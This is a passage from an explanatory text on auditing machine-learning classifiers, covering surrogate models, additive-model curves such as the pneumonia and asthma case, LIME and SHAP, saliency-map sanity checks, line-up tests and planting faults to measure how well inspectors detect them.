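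A local surrogate instead describes the classifier only near one case. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures how closely the surrogate matches the classifier on slightly altered copies of that case, and also checks whether similar cases receive similar explanations. Such a surrogate could show why the classifier refused one of the 200 applicants, but the auditor would first have to pick that applicant.

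A surrogate with high fidelity to a classifier can still be a poor replacement for it. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a simple linear model closely matched the output of a network that predicted medical insurance costs, with a fidelity score of 0.92, but predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did.

### Rudin's case against surrogates

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions call for a model that is readable from the start. She argues that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the classifier perfectly, nobody would need the classifier. A surrogate with 90% fidelity misdescribes one case in ten, and since the user can't tell which case that is, Rudin concludes that neither the surrogate nor the classifier deserves trust. Using a surrogate also gives the auditor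 two models to check instead of one.

A perfect surrogate is possible, even though it would make the original classifier unnecessary. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that require the surrogate to give the same output as the classifier for every possible case, as well as weaker guarantees that still go beyond agreement on a finite sample. It also notes that programs that search for the best possible tree or rule list could produce surrogates if given the classifier's outputs instead of the true classes. But an exact copy of a complicated classifier may be too large to read.

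Rudin's more serious objection is that a surrogate can match a classifier's outputs exactly while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other features that are correlated with race. The distinction affects what an auditor can claim about how the program computes the scores, but it doesn't settle whether they are fair.

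Fidelity can't resolve this problem because it compares only outputs. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a stricter set of four tests for simple rules that describe large networks trained in advance to classify rows from many different tables. A rule must track the strength of the network's predictions as well as the chosen class, come within three percentage points of its accuracy, and agree with it well beyond chance. It must also still match the network after the researchers alter it so that only the components named in the rule still function. For several versions of a network called TabICL, a rule based on a prototype of each class passed all four tests. This method requires access to the network's components. The rule also describes how the network compares cases internally, so an auditor would still have to work out what it means for, say, applicants who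 phone.

### What defenders of surrogates answer

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that explanations added after training are useful even though they only approximate the classifier. Scientific models also contain deliberate simplifications, and doctors rely on colleagues' explanations that may not describe how those colleagues reached a judgment.

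Hatherley and colleagues base their case for explanations partly on experiments. Wang and Yin (2021) found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. Senoner and colleagues (2024) found that radiologists who saw which parts of a chest X-ray had influenced the program identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately than those who used the program without this information. These radiologists were also more likely to follow the program when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues add that explanations can help doctors justify a decision, especially when combined with information about how the system was built and tested.

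These benefits matter to everyday users of a classifier, but they don't show that a surrogate would expose a bad rule. The X-ray experiment used highlighted images instead of extracted rules. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge a 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that explanations may fail to reveal spurious cues, and another study in which explanations made people's decisions worse. Rudin is more optimistic than her title suggests about one case, a network that relied on the word "portable" in chest X-rays, a sign of the equipment used. She writes that even an explained black box would have revealed this.

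In an audit, an extracted rule can give the auditor a lead to test on the classifier itself, for instance that people who apply by phone seem to be refused more often. Extracted rules can't show that the classifier has no faults, because the surrogate model they come from may not reproduce every fault.

### Whether the black box is needed

The dispute matters less if a readable model predicts as well as an unreadable one. Ming and colleagues take the view that readable models often predict worse. They cite a hospital project in which a neural network clearly outperformed logistic regression, but the medical experts chose logistic regression because they thought a network they couldn't inspect was too risky.

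Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate than black boxes when the data has meaningful features, such as age or number of past offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Readers can see that the first rule uses sex and debate whether it should. A 2018 competition asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it, but readable models performed just as well as the black boxes.

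Rudin explains such results with the Rashomon set, the set of reasonably accurate models that a dataset allows. If the set is large, at least one of its models is probably readable. She presents this as a theory that still needs testing, and says that finding the readable model can take a lot of computing and expert work.

In more recent results, the performance gap between black boxes and readable models falls between the two views. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared four kinds of black box with an additive spline model, which adds up the values of one curve per feature, so an auditor can read each curve separately. They measured how often each model ranked a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Averaged over real data sets, the black boxes scored 0.917, the additive model 0.900 and a plain linear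 model 0.883.

In a loan book, the first two scores would mean the black box ranks 917 of 1,000 such pairs correctly and the additive model 900. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the difference to interactions, such as a long term being risky only for applicants with fair credit, which the additive model's separate curves can't represent. A rule can represent an interaction, but they didn't test rule lists. Their black-box score is also an average of four models, so the best one for a given data set may outperform the additive model by more.

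A lender can't work out from an average how much accuracy it would lose by switching to a readable model. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. An auditor can ask for that comparison without waiting for a law, and if the readable model does as well, the lender has little reason to keep a classifier that needs a surrogate.

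## Inspecting other classifiers through charts and heat maps

An auditor can read all of the additive model in Selbæk and Hammer's comparison, even though it has no rules, because it consists of one curve per feature. A black box has no such curves, so the auditor has to compute charts or heat maps from it, and these are easier to misread.

### Additive models

For each case, an additive model reads one value off each curve and adds them up:

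score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a starting score shared by all cases, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the height of the curve for feature j at the case's value xⱼ. With two classes, the score is usually the log odds, which converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of −2.2 means a probability of about 10%, and a score of 0 means 50%.

The auditor sees one chart per feature. The feature raises the predicted risk where the curve is above zero and lowers it where the curve is below zero. Some versions add terms for pairs of features, drawn as small heat maps. The charts show the classifier itself, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether they match it. A fault may appear as a slope in the wrong direction, a sudden jump, or a dip where there are few records.

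In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted such a model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom died. A hospital could use it to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. The model used 46 features and ten pairs of features. It assigned a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor about 86% of the time, compared with 85% for a random forest and 84% for logistic regression.

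Its age curve is flat up to 50 and climbs steeply from 66 to 90, with small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the jump at 67. They suggest that the jump at 86 might reflect a change in how doctors treat patients over 85, though it could also be an artefact. They doubt the drop is real, because very few patients were over 95.

The heart-rate curve looked odd for another reason. The records give a heart rate of 0 for 91% of the patients, meaning that it was normal or not measured. They contain no values between 40 and 120, but the curve crosses this range anyway. An auditor should therefore ask for a histogram of the records under each curve, as Caruana and colleagues recommend.

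### Why asthma seemed to lower the risk

The pneumonia data came from the mid-1990s hospital project that Ming and colleagues cite, in which researchers chose logistic regression over more accurate neural networks. They were worried because another program had learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would send asthmatics home without the treatment that had kept their risk low. Asthma was a spurious cue, and a test set could not expose it, just as it could not expose the phone rule in the loan book.

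The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew how to correct this, for instance by removing the feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they feared similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the researchers could see the weight responsible and change it.

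Two decades later, the asthma chart from Caruana and colleagues' additive model showed the same lower risk. The model's charts for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed a lower risk, which nobody on the original project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care, but they wanted further investigation before changing either curve.

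### What editing a curve repairs

The model's owner can set the asthma curve to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. As an invented example, suppose a hospital admits patients whose predicted risk of death is above 15%. For one asthmatic patient, everything except asthma adds up to a score of −1.7.

| Asthma curve | Asthma adds | Total score | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
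| As learned | −0.3 | −2.0 | 11.9% | Send home |
| Set to zero | 0 | −1.7 | 15.4% | Admit |
| Redrawn | +0.3 | −1.4 | 19.8% | Admit |

The edit changes this patient's prediction immediately, but the data can't show whether 0, +0.3 or some other value is right. Finding the right value would require knowing how asthmatics fare without intensive care, and Caruana (2017) points out in slides that collecting such data would be unethical.

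Setting the asthma curve to zero may also leave part of the problem in other curves. The pneumonia records include wheezing, which is common in asthmatics, so some of the benefit of intensive care may appear in the wheezing curve, which the edit doesn't change. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining could make the problem worse, because wheezing might then stand in for asthma. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining can change the curves of correlated features.

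In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) presented GAM Changer, a program for editing such curves, and worked with a physician to use it on the same pneumonia model. They set the effect of asthma to zero, so that the model treated asthmatics as having average risk. They called this edit conservative and said further experiments were needed to show whether it was enough.

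They also raised the curve for patients over 100 to the level of slightly younger ones. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, but the edit caused two new errors among the 28 affected patients in the sample. The program also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. An auditor reviewing an edit should therefore check its effect on the people it affects as well as on overall accuracy. Even that check has limits, because the old records include the effect of the old treatment, so a correct edit to the asthma curve could make the model look worse on them.

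People who know the field may disagree about whether to edit a model. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists, four of whom worked in finance, a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay. According to one curve, borrowers with almost no debt relative to their income were less likely to repay than those with a little more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the curve anyway, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. A third left it alone, and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts first.

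The curves also depend on the learning algorithm. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that different algorithms can produce equally accurate additive models with different or contradictory curves. They also found that models using only a few features could miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. If a curve looks suspicious, an auditor can fit a second model with another algorithm to see whether the shape persists. If it doesn't, the auditor learns more about the data than about the installed model, which still uses its own curve.

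### Partial dependence and individual curves

A neural network or a random forest has no separate curve for each feature, but an auditor can compute something similar from its outputs. To see the effect of one feature, the auditor sets it to the same value v in every record, leaves the other features alone, and averages the outputs:

PD(v) = (1 ÷ n) × Σ F(v, the other features of record i)

F is the classifier's output and n is the number of records. Repeating this for several values of v gives a partial dependence curve. Suppose a network predicts default from credit history and the term of the loan:

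| Applicant | Credit history | Actual term | Output with three years | Output with five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fair | Five years | 20% | 80% |
| B | Fair | Three years | 20% | 80% |
| C | Good | Five years | 10% | 10% |
| D | Good | Three years | 10% | 10% |
| Average | | | 15% | 45% |

The partial dependence curve rises from 15% to 45%, but this 30-point rise is an average. The longer term adds 60 percentage points to the risk of default for applicants A and B and nothing for C and D. An auditor can see this by replacing the average with one line per applicant, called an individual conditional expectation curve. If the lines fan out or cross, the effect of the feature depends on something else, and the auditor can colour them by another feature to find out what.

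For an additive model, the individual curves are all parallel when plotted on the score scale, and partial dependence gives back the model's own curve, moved up or down by a constant. For other classifiers, both kinds of chart can mislead when features are correlated. Suppose another network uses age and years in the current job. To find the point of the curve for age 22, the auditor gives everyone that age:

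| Applicant | Actual age | Years in job | Output with age 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 22 | 1 | 30% |
| F | 30 | 5 | 20% |
| G | 50 | 25 | 70% |
| H | 60 | 35 | 80% |
| Average | | | 50% |

Applicants G and H are now listed as 22 years old, with more than 22 years in their jobs. The training data included no one like this, so the network's outputs for them could be almost anything. The chart shows a risk of 50% at age 22, but the average for the two rows that describe possible people is only 25%. Because the chart includes the impossible applicants, an auditor who trusted it might conclude that the network treats young applicants harshly.

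To avoid this, the auditor can plot the two features against each other before computing the curve, and then draw each applicant's line only over plausible ages. The auditor can also average the outputs only for applicants who are actually about 22. This leaves out the impossible applicants, but it mixes the effect of being young with the effect of having a new job.

### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP explain one decision at a time, usually with a bar chart that has one bar per feature. The side a bar is on shows whether that feature pushed the output towards a class or away from it.

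LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes altered copies of the case being explained, runs them through the classifier, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The bars in a LIME chart show the linear model's coefficients. This model is a local surrogate and has the same weaknesses as other surrogates if its fidelity is low.

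For applicant A, who has fair credit and a five-year term, there are four possible copies. If each change halves a copy's weight, the copy with only good credit and the copy with only a three-year term each count half as much as the original, and the copy with both changes counts a quarter as much. With these weights, the best-fitting linear model adds 50 points for fair credit and 40 for the five-year term. If all four copies count equally, the bars shrink to 40 and 30. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how LIME defines "close".

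SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff among the players who produced it. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the classifier's output for this case and its average output. SHAP reveals the case's features one at a time, fills in the hidden ones with values from other records, and measures how much the expected output changes at each step. A feature's bar shows the average change from revealing it, taken over all possible orders.

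The network's average output for the four applicants is 30%. Revealing A's fair credit raises the expected output to 50%, and revealing the five-year term then raises it to 80%. In the opposite order, the term raises it to 45% and fair credit to 80%. Fair credit adds 20 points in one order and 35 in the other, for an average of 27.5. The term adds 30 and 15, for an average of 22.5. The two bars add up to 50 points, the gap between A's 80% and the average of 30%.

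| Method | Bar for fair credit | Bar for five-year term |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, closer copies count more | 50 | 40 |
| LIME, all copies count equally | 40 | 30 |
| SHAP | 27.5 | 22.5 |

If A had a good credit history, the output would fall from 80% to 10%, but none of these bars shows that 70-point drop. A SHAP bar is a feature's share of the difference from the average applicant, and a LIME bar is a slope fitted to a neighbourhood. Reading either as the effect of changing a feature would be a mistake, especially when the feature works only in combination with another, as fair credit does here.

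A fault such as the phone rule would appear as a long bar for phone applications in many refusals. The auditor would still have to find out why phone applicants used to default. If two features carry nearly the same information, their bars may split the effect so that neither stands out. Filling in hidden features from other records can also create impossible applicants, as partial dependence can.

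### When explanation methods disagree

Twenty features can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so programs have to approximate SHAP values or use the classifier's structure to calculate them. KernelSHAP uses sampling and works with any classifier. TreeSHAP uses the branches of decision trees to calculate the values quickly. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) compared both with LIME on one random forest, trained on a standard set of 1,000 German credit applicants with 20 features. The forest had 200 trees and classified about 76% of 300 test applicants correctly.

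Their program divides each feature into intervals or categories and colours each one by its average attribution, meaning the average length and direction of the bars. It also extracts the forest's rules and draws a square on each interval or category. The square is larger when more rules for the chosen class use that interval or category.

All three methods linked savings below 100 marks to bad credit, and many rules for that class mentioned this category. The methods also broadly agreed that long or large loans raised the risk. The effect of age was less clear. TreeSHAP and LIME linked the youngest applicants to higher risk and several older groups to lower risk, but KernelSHAP found little effect for anyone except the youngest. Both SHAP programs estimate Shapley values for the same forest, so this difference must come from their methods of calculation.

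For another feature, whether the applicant had other instalment plans, the three methods agreed but the rules suggested the opposite. That doesn't show which is wrong. The squares count rules, and a rule deep in a tree may affect very few applicants, so a feature can appear in many rules without changing many predictions. The attributions are averages, so positive and negative effects within one interval can cancel out.

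Kathirgamanathan and colleagues treat disagreements between the methods as places to investigate, since they may point to interactions, sparse data or an abrupt change in the classifier's output. They judged agreement by eye rather than calculating it. They also warn that agreement doesn't make the classifier correct, fair or causally valid. All three methods would probably agree about the phone rule, because the network would be using it.

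Data scientists often face such disagreements but have no streamlined way to resolve them, according to interviews by Krishna and colleagues that *XALIGN* cites. Choosing the method before seeing the results helps in an audit, because anyone who tries several methods can pick the most convenient chart. People can also design explanations to mislead.

An auditor can often settle a specific disagreement by testing the classifier directly. If LIME and SHAP differ on how much the five-year term matters for applicant A, the auditor can change the term to three years and see that the output falls from 80% to 20%. This works as long as an applicant with the changed data could exist.

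### Heat maps over images

A photograph has too many features for a bar chart, since every pixel is at least one feature. Programs therefore draw the attributions as a heat map over the image. The simplest heat map colours each pixel i by the gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score S for a class changes with the pixel's brightness xᵢ.

Suppose the score depends on only two pixels, S = 3x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is black (0) and x₂ is bright (0.8). The gradients are 3 and 1, so a gradient map highlights the black pixel, where a small change would affect the score most, even though that pixel adds nothing to the current score. Another common map multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness. This gives 0 and 0.8, so only the bright pixel stands out, which is closer to showing how much each pixel contributes to the score.

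Layer-wise relevance propagation also divides the score among the pixels. It starts at the network's output and works backwards, splitting each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same at every layer.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared gradient and relevance maps for a network that played the video game Breakout. The relevance maps highlighted the ball, while the gradient maps highlighted the area around it, where the ball would have to be to change the output most. The gradient maps also did not highlight the tunnels that the trained network dug through the wall of bricks, although these had become an important part of its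 play.

### The horse classifier and the photographer's tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues used relevance maps to examine two image classifiers, a deep neural network and an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise small patches of an image. Both had excellent test accuracy on a standard set of 9,963 photographs, including on horses.

The network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider. The older classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner of some images, where a small tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. Nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade, and the test images had them too.

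The team then cut the tag out of some images, which greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" output but hardly affected the network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the heat map because they show how the classifier responded when only the tag changed.

Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, Hans was reading the questioner's face and couldn't answer without seeing one.

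Looking through thousands of maps one by one takes too long, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method called spectral relevance analysis. It computes a relevance map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to the same size, and groups similar ones together. It also calculates eigenvalues from the similarities between maps, and a large gap between two successive eigenvalues suggests that the maps form clearly separate groups. A person then looks at a few groups instead of every image.

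For the older classifier's horse pictures, the method found four groups. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other features of a riding setting in another. In the remaining two, they highlighted the tag, with upright images in one group and wide images in the other. The team already knew about the tag from single maps, but the groups showed that the classifier regularly relied on it.

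Using the method, the team also found a fault they had missed when they inspected the neural network's maps by eye. The network accepts only square images, so the team had filled in the borders of images that weren't square. In aeroplane images, the added border was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing how they filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

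A group doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, so someone still has to recognise the tag or the border as irrelevant. A cue that appears in only two or three images may not form a group, and shrinking the maps can blur a small cue. Grouping works best for a fault that occurs often and in roughly the same place, as the tag and the blue border did.

### Maps that survive scrambled weights

A heat map can look convincing even when it depends little on the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that some heat maps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no classifier. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, even though the outline comes from the photograph.

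"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposes two tests. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares each new heat map with the original. If the map depends on what the network learned, it should change. The paper applies this test to several networks, including Inception v3, a large image classifier whose weights were randomized in 17 steps.

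| Map | What it computes | Result of scrambling the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a small change in each pixel | Changed |
| GradCAM | Regions that raise the class score, taken from a late layer | Changed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times pixel value | Signs changed, but the bird remained visible |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients summed while the image fades in from a blank one, times pixel value | Signs changed, but the bird remained visible |
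| Guided backpropagation | Gradient with negative values removed on the way back | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times guided backpropagation | Almost no change |

The middle two are the most problematic for visual inspection. When the comparison distinguished pixels that counted for the class from those that counted against it, agreement between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as scrambling began, but a viewer could still see a bird in the new maps. This is largely because both methods multiply the gradients by the pixel values, so bright parts of the picture remain visible whatever the gradients are.

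The second test trains a new network on the training images with their labels shuffled. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on these images but did no better than chance on test images. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst could mistake some of the other maps for legitimate explanations. An analyst could make the same mistake with medical scans if a network had learned from randomly assigned diagnoses.

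The same concern applies to relevance maps. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that one version of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same result as gradient × input for a common type of network. The horse classifier was a different type, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly, but it is another reason to give more weight to the experiments with the tag than to the map.

Later work has made the case against guided backpropagation less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the weight test depend on the task. Its experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Gradient maps and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object and looked different for a random network, so both passed. When an image has a single large object, a map that follows the object looks right for any network, so a failed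 test may partly reflect the choice of images.

The tests have nevertheless become a common check. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied them to programs that both locate and name objects. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that some methods do well on other quality measures even though their maps don't depend on the network's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the weight test on a new image classifier designed to produce its own maps. The maps changed a lot when the weights did, which the paper takes as evidence that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses.

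The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. A map that changes with the weights may still highlight the wrong pixels, since even a random pattern would pass if it changed whenever the weights did. An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on a particular region should cover that region or paste it into another image, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag, and see whether the classifier's output changes.

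## Testing what the inspector saw, and the inspector

After inspecting the data, the rules and the charts, an auditor has a list of suspicious patterns. Some arose by chance, and others are real but don't affect the classifier. The auditor has probably also missed some faults, and the only way to find out how many is to test the auditor.

### Hiding the real chart among decoys

In 2009, Buja and colleagues proposed the line-up test to check whether a pattern on a chart is more than the result of chance. The auditor hides the real chart among 19 decoys drawn from data without the pattern, and asks someone who hasn't seen the real chart to pick the one that differs most. If the real data have no pattern either, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real chart, so a correct pick is evidence of a pattern at the 5% level.

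According to *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023), the same procedure must draw all 20 charts, and their positions must be random. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) warns against giving the real data their own colour, because the colour would make them stand out whether or not they contain a pattern.

To test the phone pattern in the loan book, the auditor could draw two bars, one for the default rate among phone applicants and one for everyone else. Shuffling the classes among the 800 training loans gives a decoy with the same 160 defaults spread at random. Both bars in a decoy will be near 20%, while the phone bar in the real chart will be near 80%, so any viewer should pick out the real chart. A chart of all the features would be a poor choice because it would stand out on credit history alone, and a correct pick would not confirm anything about phones.

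The income rule needs different decoys because the learner searched for it. Suppose the auditor sorts the 800 loans by income and shuffles the classes. Any given four neighbouring loans have only a 0.16% chance of all being defaults, but there are 797 such groups, so a shuffled loan book contains about 1.2 all-default groups on average. A fair decoy is therefore the best narrow band the learner can find in shuffled data. A band with four defaulters would look ordinary among 19 such decoys.

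*To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) notes that a viewer may judge even a simple scatterplot for clumps, steady trends and skew. An auditor searches for patterns in much the same way, so some of what they find may be due to chance. If they look at 20 unrelated features, each with a 5% chance of looking striking by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

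A panel of viewers can take the test too. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) defines the p-value as the probability that at least as many viewers would pick the real chart if it were no different from the decoys. With five viewers, at least one picks it by luck 23% of the time, but two or more do so only about 2% of the time. These figures assume that the viewers choose independently, which is doubtful because they all see the same real chart, and if it happens to look odd, several of them will pick it. In the extreme case where all five always make the same choice, five correct picks are no stronger evidence than one.

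A rule can pass the test and still be unsafe. *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014) points out that interpreting a pick requires knowing the context of the data and how the decoys were made. The phone rule would pass easily, because phone applicants did default more often in those years.

### Rules with few cases

A line-up takes some effort, and for a single rule a short calculation may be enough. Suppose a rule is right about all 12 of the test cases it covers. If its true accuracy is p, the chance of 12 correct answers in a row is p¹². Setting this to 5% gives

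p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

This is the one-sided 95% lower bound. A rule with a true accuracy below 78% would have a perfect record on 12 cases less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can reasonably claim an accuracy of at least 78%, but not 100%. The bound rises slowly with the number of cases:

| Test cases, all correct | Lower bound on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 12 | 78% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
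| 299 | 99% |

A single error makes a large difference. With 11 of 12 correct, the bound drops to about 66%.

The calculation works only for cases that played no part in making or choosing the rule. It also fails if the auditor picks out the best of many rules afterwards. Suppose a classifier has 30 rules, each with 12 test cases and a true accuracy of 80%. About two will have perfect records by luck, and an auditor is likely to trust those two. To cover all 30 rules at once, the auditor can divide the 5% by 30, which lowers the bound for a perfect record from 78% to 59%.

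### Changing the suspect feature

Neither test shows whether a black box uses the pattern. To find out, the auditor changes the suspect feature and watches the output, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted a photographer's tag onto a picture of a car. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) measures this effect with a spurious score. The score is calculated on cases that lack the cue and that the classifier does not put in the suspect class, and it is the share that move to that class when the cue is added.

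Suppose the lender's neural network classifies 150 branch applicants as good risks. The auditor then changes only "branch" to "phone" in each record. If the network now predicts default for 60 of them, the spurious score is 40%. In their experiments, Adebayo and colleagues called a network faulty if it scored above 85% for any planted cue, and clean if it scored below 10% for all of them. A network at 40% fits neither label, but the lender would still have to deal with it.

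The small-sample bound applies here too. The auditor needs at least 29 changed records to claim with 95% confidence that the score is below 10%, even if none of them moves to the default class.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) advises changing one concept at a time and making the change large enough to recognise. Barely visible noise can flip an image classifier's decision without revealing which concept the classifier relies on. If an inspector switched a loan applicant to "phone" and changed the branch code at the same time, they couldn't tell which change mattered.

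An unchanged output doesn't prove that the network doesn't use how people apply, because it may get the same information from another column, such as the hour of the application. If the output does change, someone still has to decide whether the feature is a legitimate reason, since changing credit history from good to fair would also move applicants to the default class. Adebayo and colleagues accept that only knowledge of the field can settle this.

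### Planting faults to test an inspector

These tests can only check faults that somebody has already noticed. To estimate how many faults an inspector misses, an experimenter plants faults in some models, leaves others clean, and asks the inspector to tell them apart.

To plant a phone fault, an experimenter could add an application channel to old loan records and mark most defaulters as phone applicants. A clean version of the records would have the same number of phone applicants, assigned at random. After training a classifier on each version, the experimenter would use the spurious score to check that the first classifier relies on the channel and the second doesn't. Without this check, the experimenter might blame an inspector for missing a fault that the classifier never learned.

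*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) builds images in a similar way, to test training methods rather than inspectors. It places pictures of clothing on unrelated backgrounds and adds a shortcut that agrees with the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the images, where chance would be 10% because there are ten classes. A matching set has no shortcut linked to the class. An experimenter could vary the strength of the shortcut to test how obvious a fault must be before inspectors notice it.

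Suppose an inspector examines 40 models, 20 with a planted fault and 20 clean, and flags 14 of the faulty models and 6 of the clean ones. The hit rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 30%. Someone who flagged 20 of the 40 models at random would catch 14 or more faulty ones only about once in 80 trials, so this inspector is probably doing better than chance. But 20 models of each kind is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 46% to 88%.

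In the experiment, 14 of the 20 alarms were right. They would do much worse in practice if faulty models were rare. Here is what would happen with 1,000 models, 5% of them faulty:

| | Inspector raises an alarm | Inspector passes the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Clean | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 320 alarms (11%) are right, so finding each fault means following up about nine alarms. Of the 680 models that pass, 15 (about 2%) are faulty, compared with 5% of all models before inspection. This may be worthwhile if each follow-up means changing one feature and rerunning the classifier, but not if it means rejecting a model that took a year to build.

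The clean models are essential. Without them, the only result is that the inspector found 14 of 20 faults, and someone who flags 70% of all models by drawing lots would do equally well. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses signal detection theory to separate two things that a hit rate mixes together: how well people tell a signal from noise, and how readily they report one. A common measure of the first is

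A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) ÷ (4H(1 − F))

where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, for inspectors whose hit rate is at least as high as their false-alarm rate. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. The last two columns again assume that 5% of models are faulty:

| Inspector | Faults found | False alarms | A′ | Alarms that are right | Passed models that are faulty |
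|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.79 | 11% | 2.2% |
| More suspicious | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.77 | 7% | 1.3% |
| Drawing lots | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 0.50 | 5% | 5% |

The two inspectors are about equally good at telling faults from non-faults. The suspicious inspector finds many more faults than the first because the suspicious one raises more alarms. A lender who fears missed faults may still prefer the suspicious one.

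*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes another design, by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which people see explanations of two models with similar accuracy, one of which has a bug, and choose the model they prefer. Guessing is right half the time, which gives a clear baseline, but auditors seldom have a bug-free model of similar accuracy for comparison.

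Experiments should also include a group that sees no explanation and a group that sees a useless one, since any extra picture might make participants pay more attention. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports such an experiment, in which the useless explanation was a map of eye-catching parts of the image, computed without the classifier. People who saw this map predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than people who saw no explanation.

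### Noticing a wrong prediction

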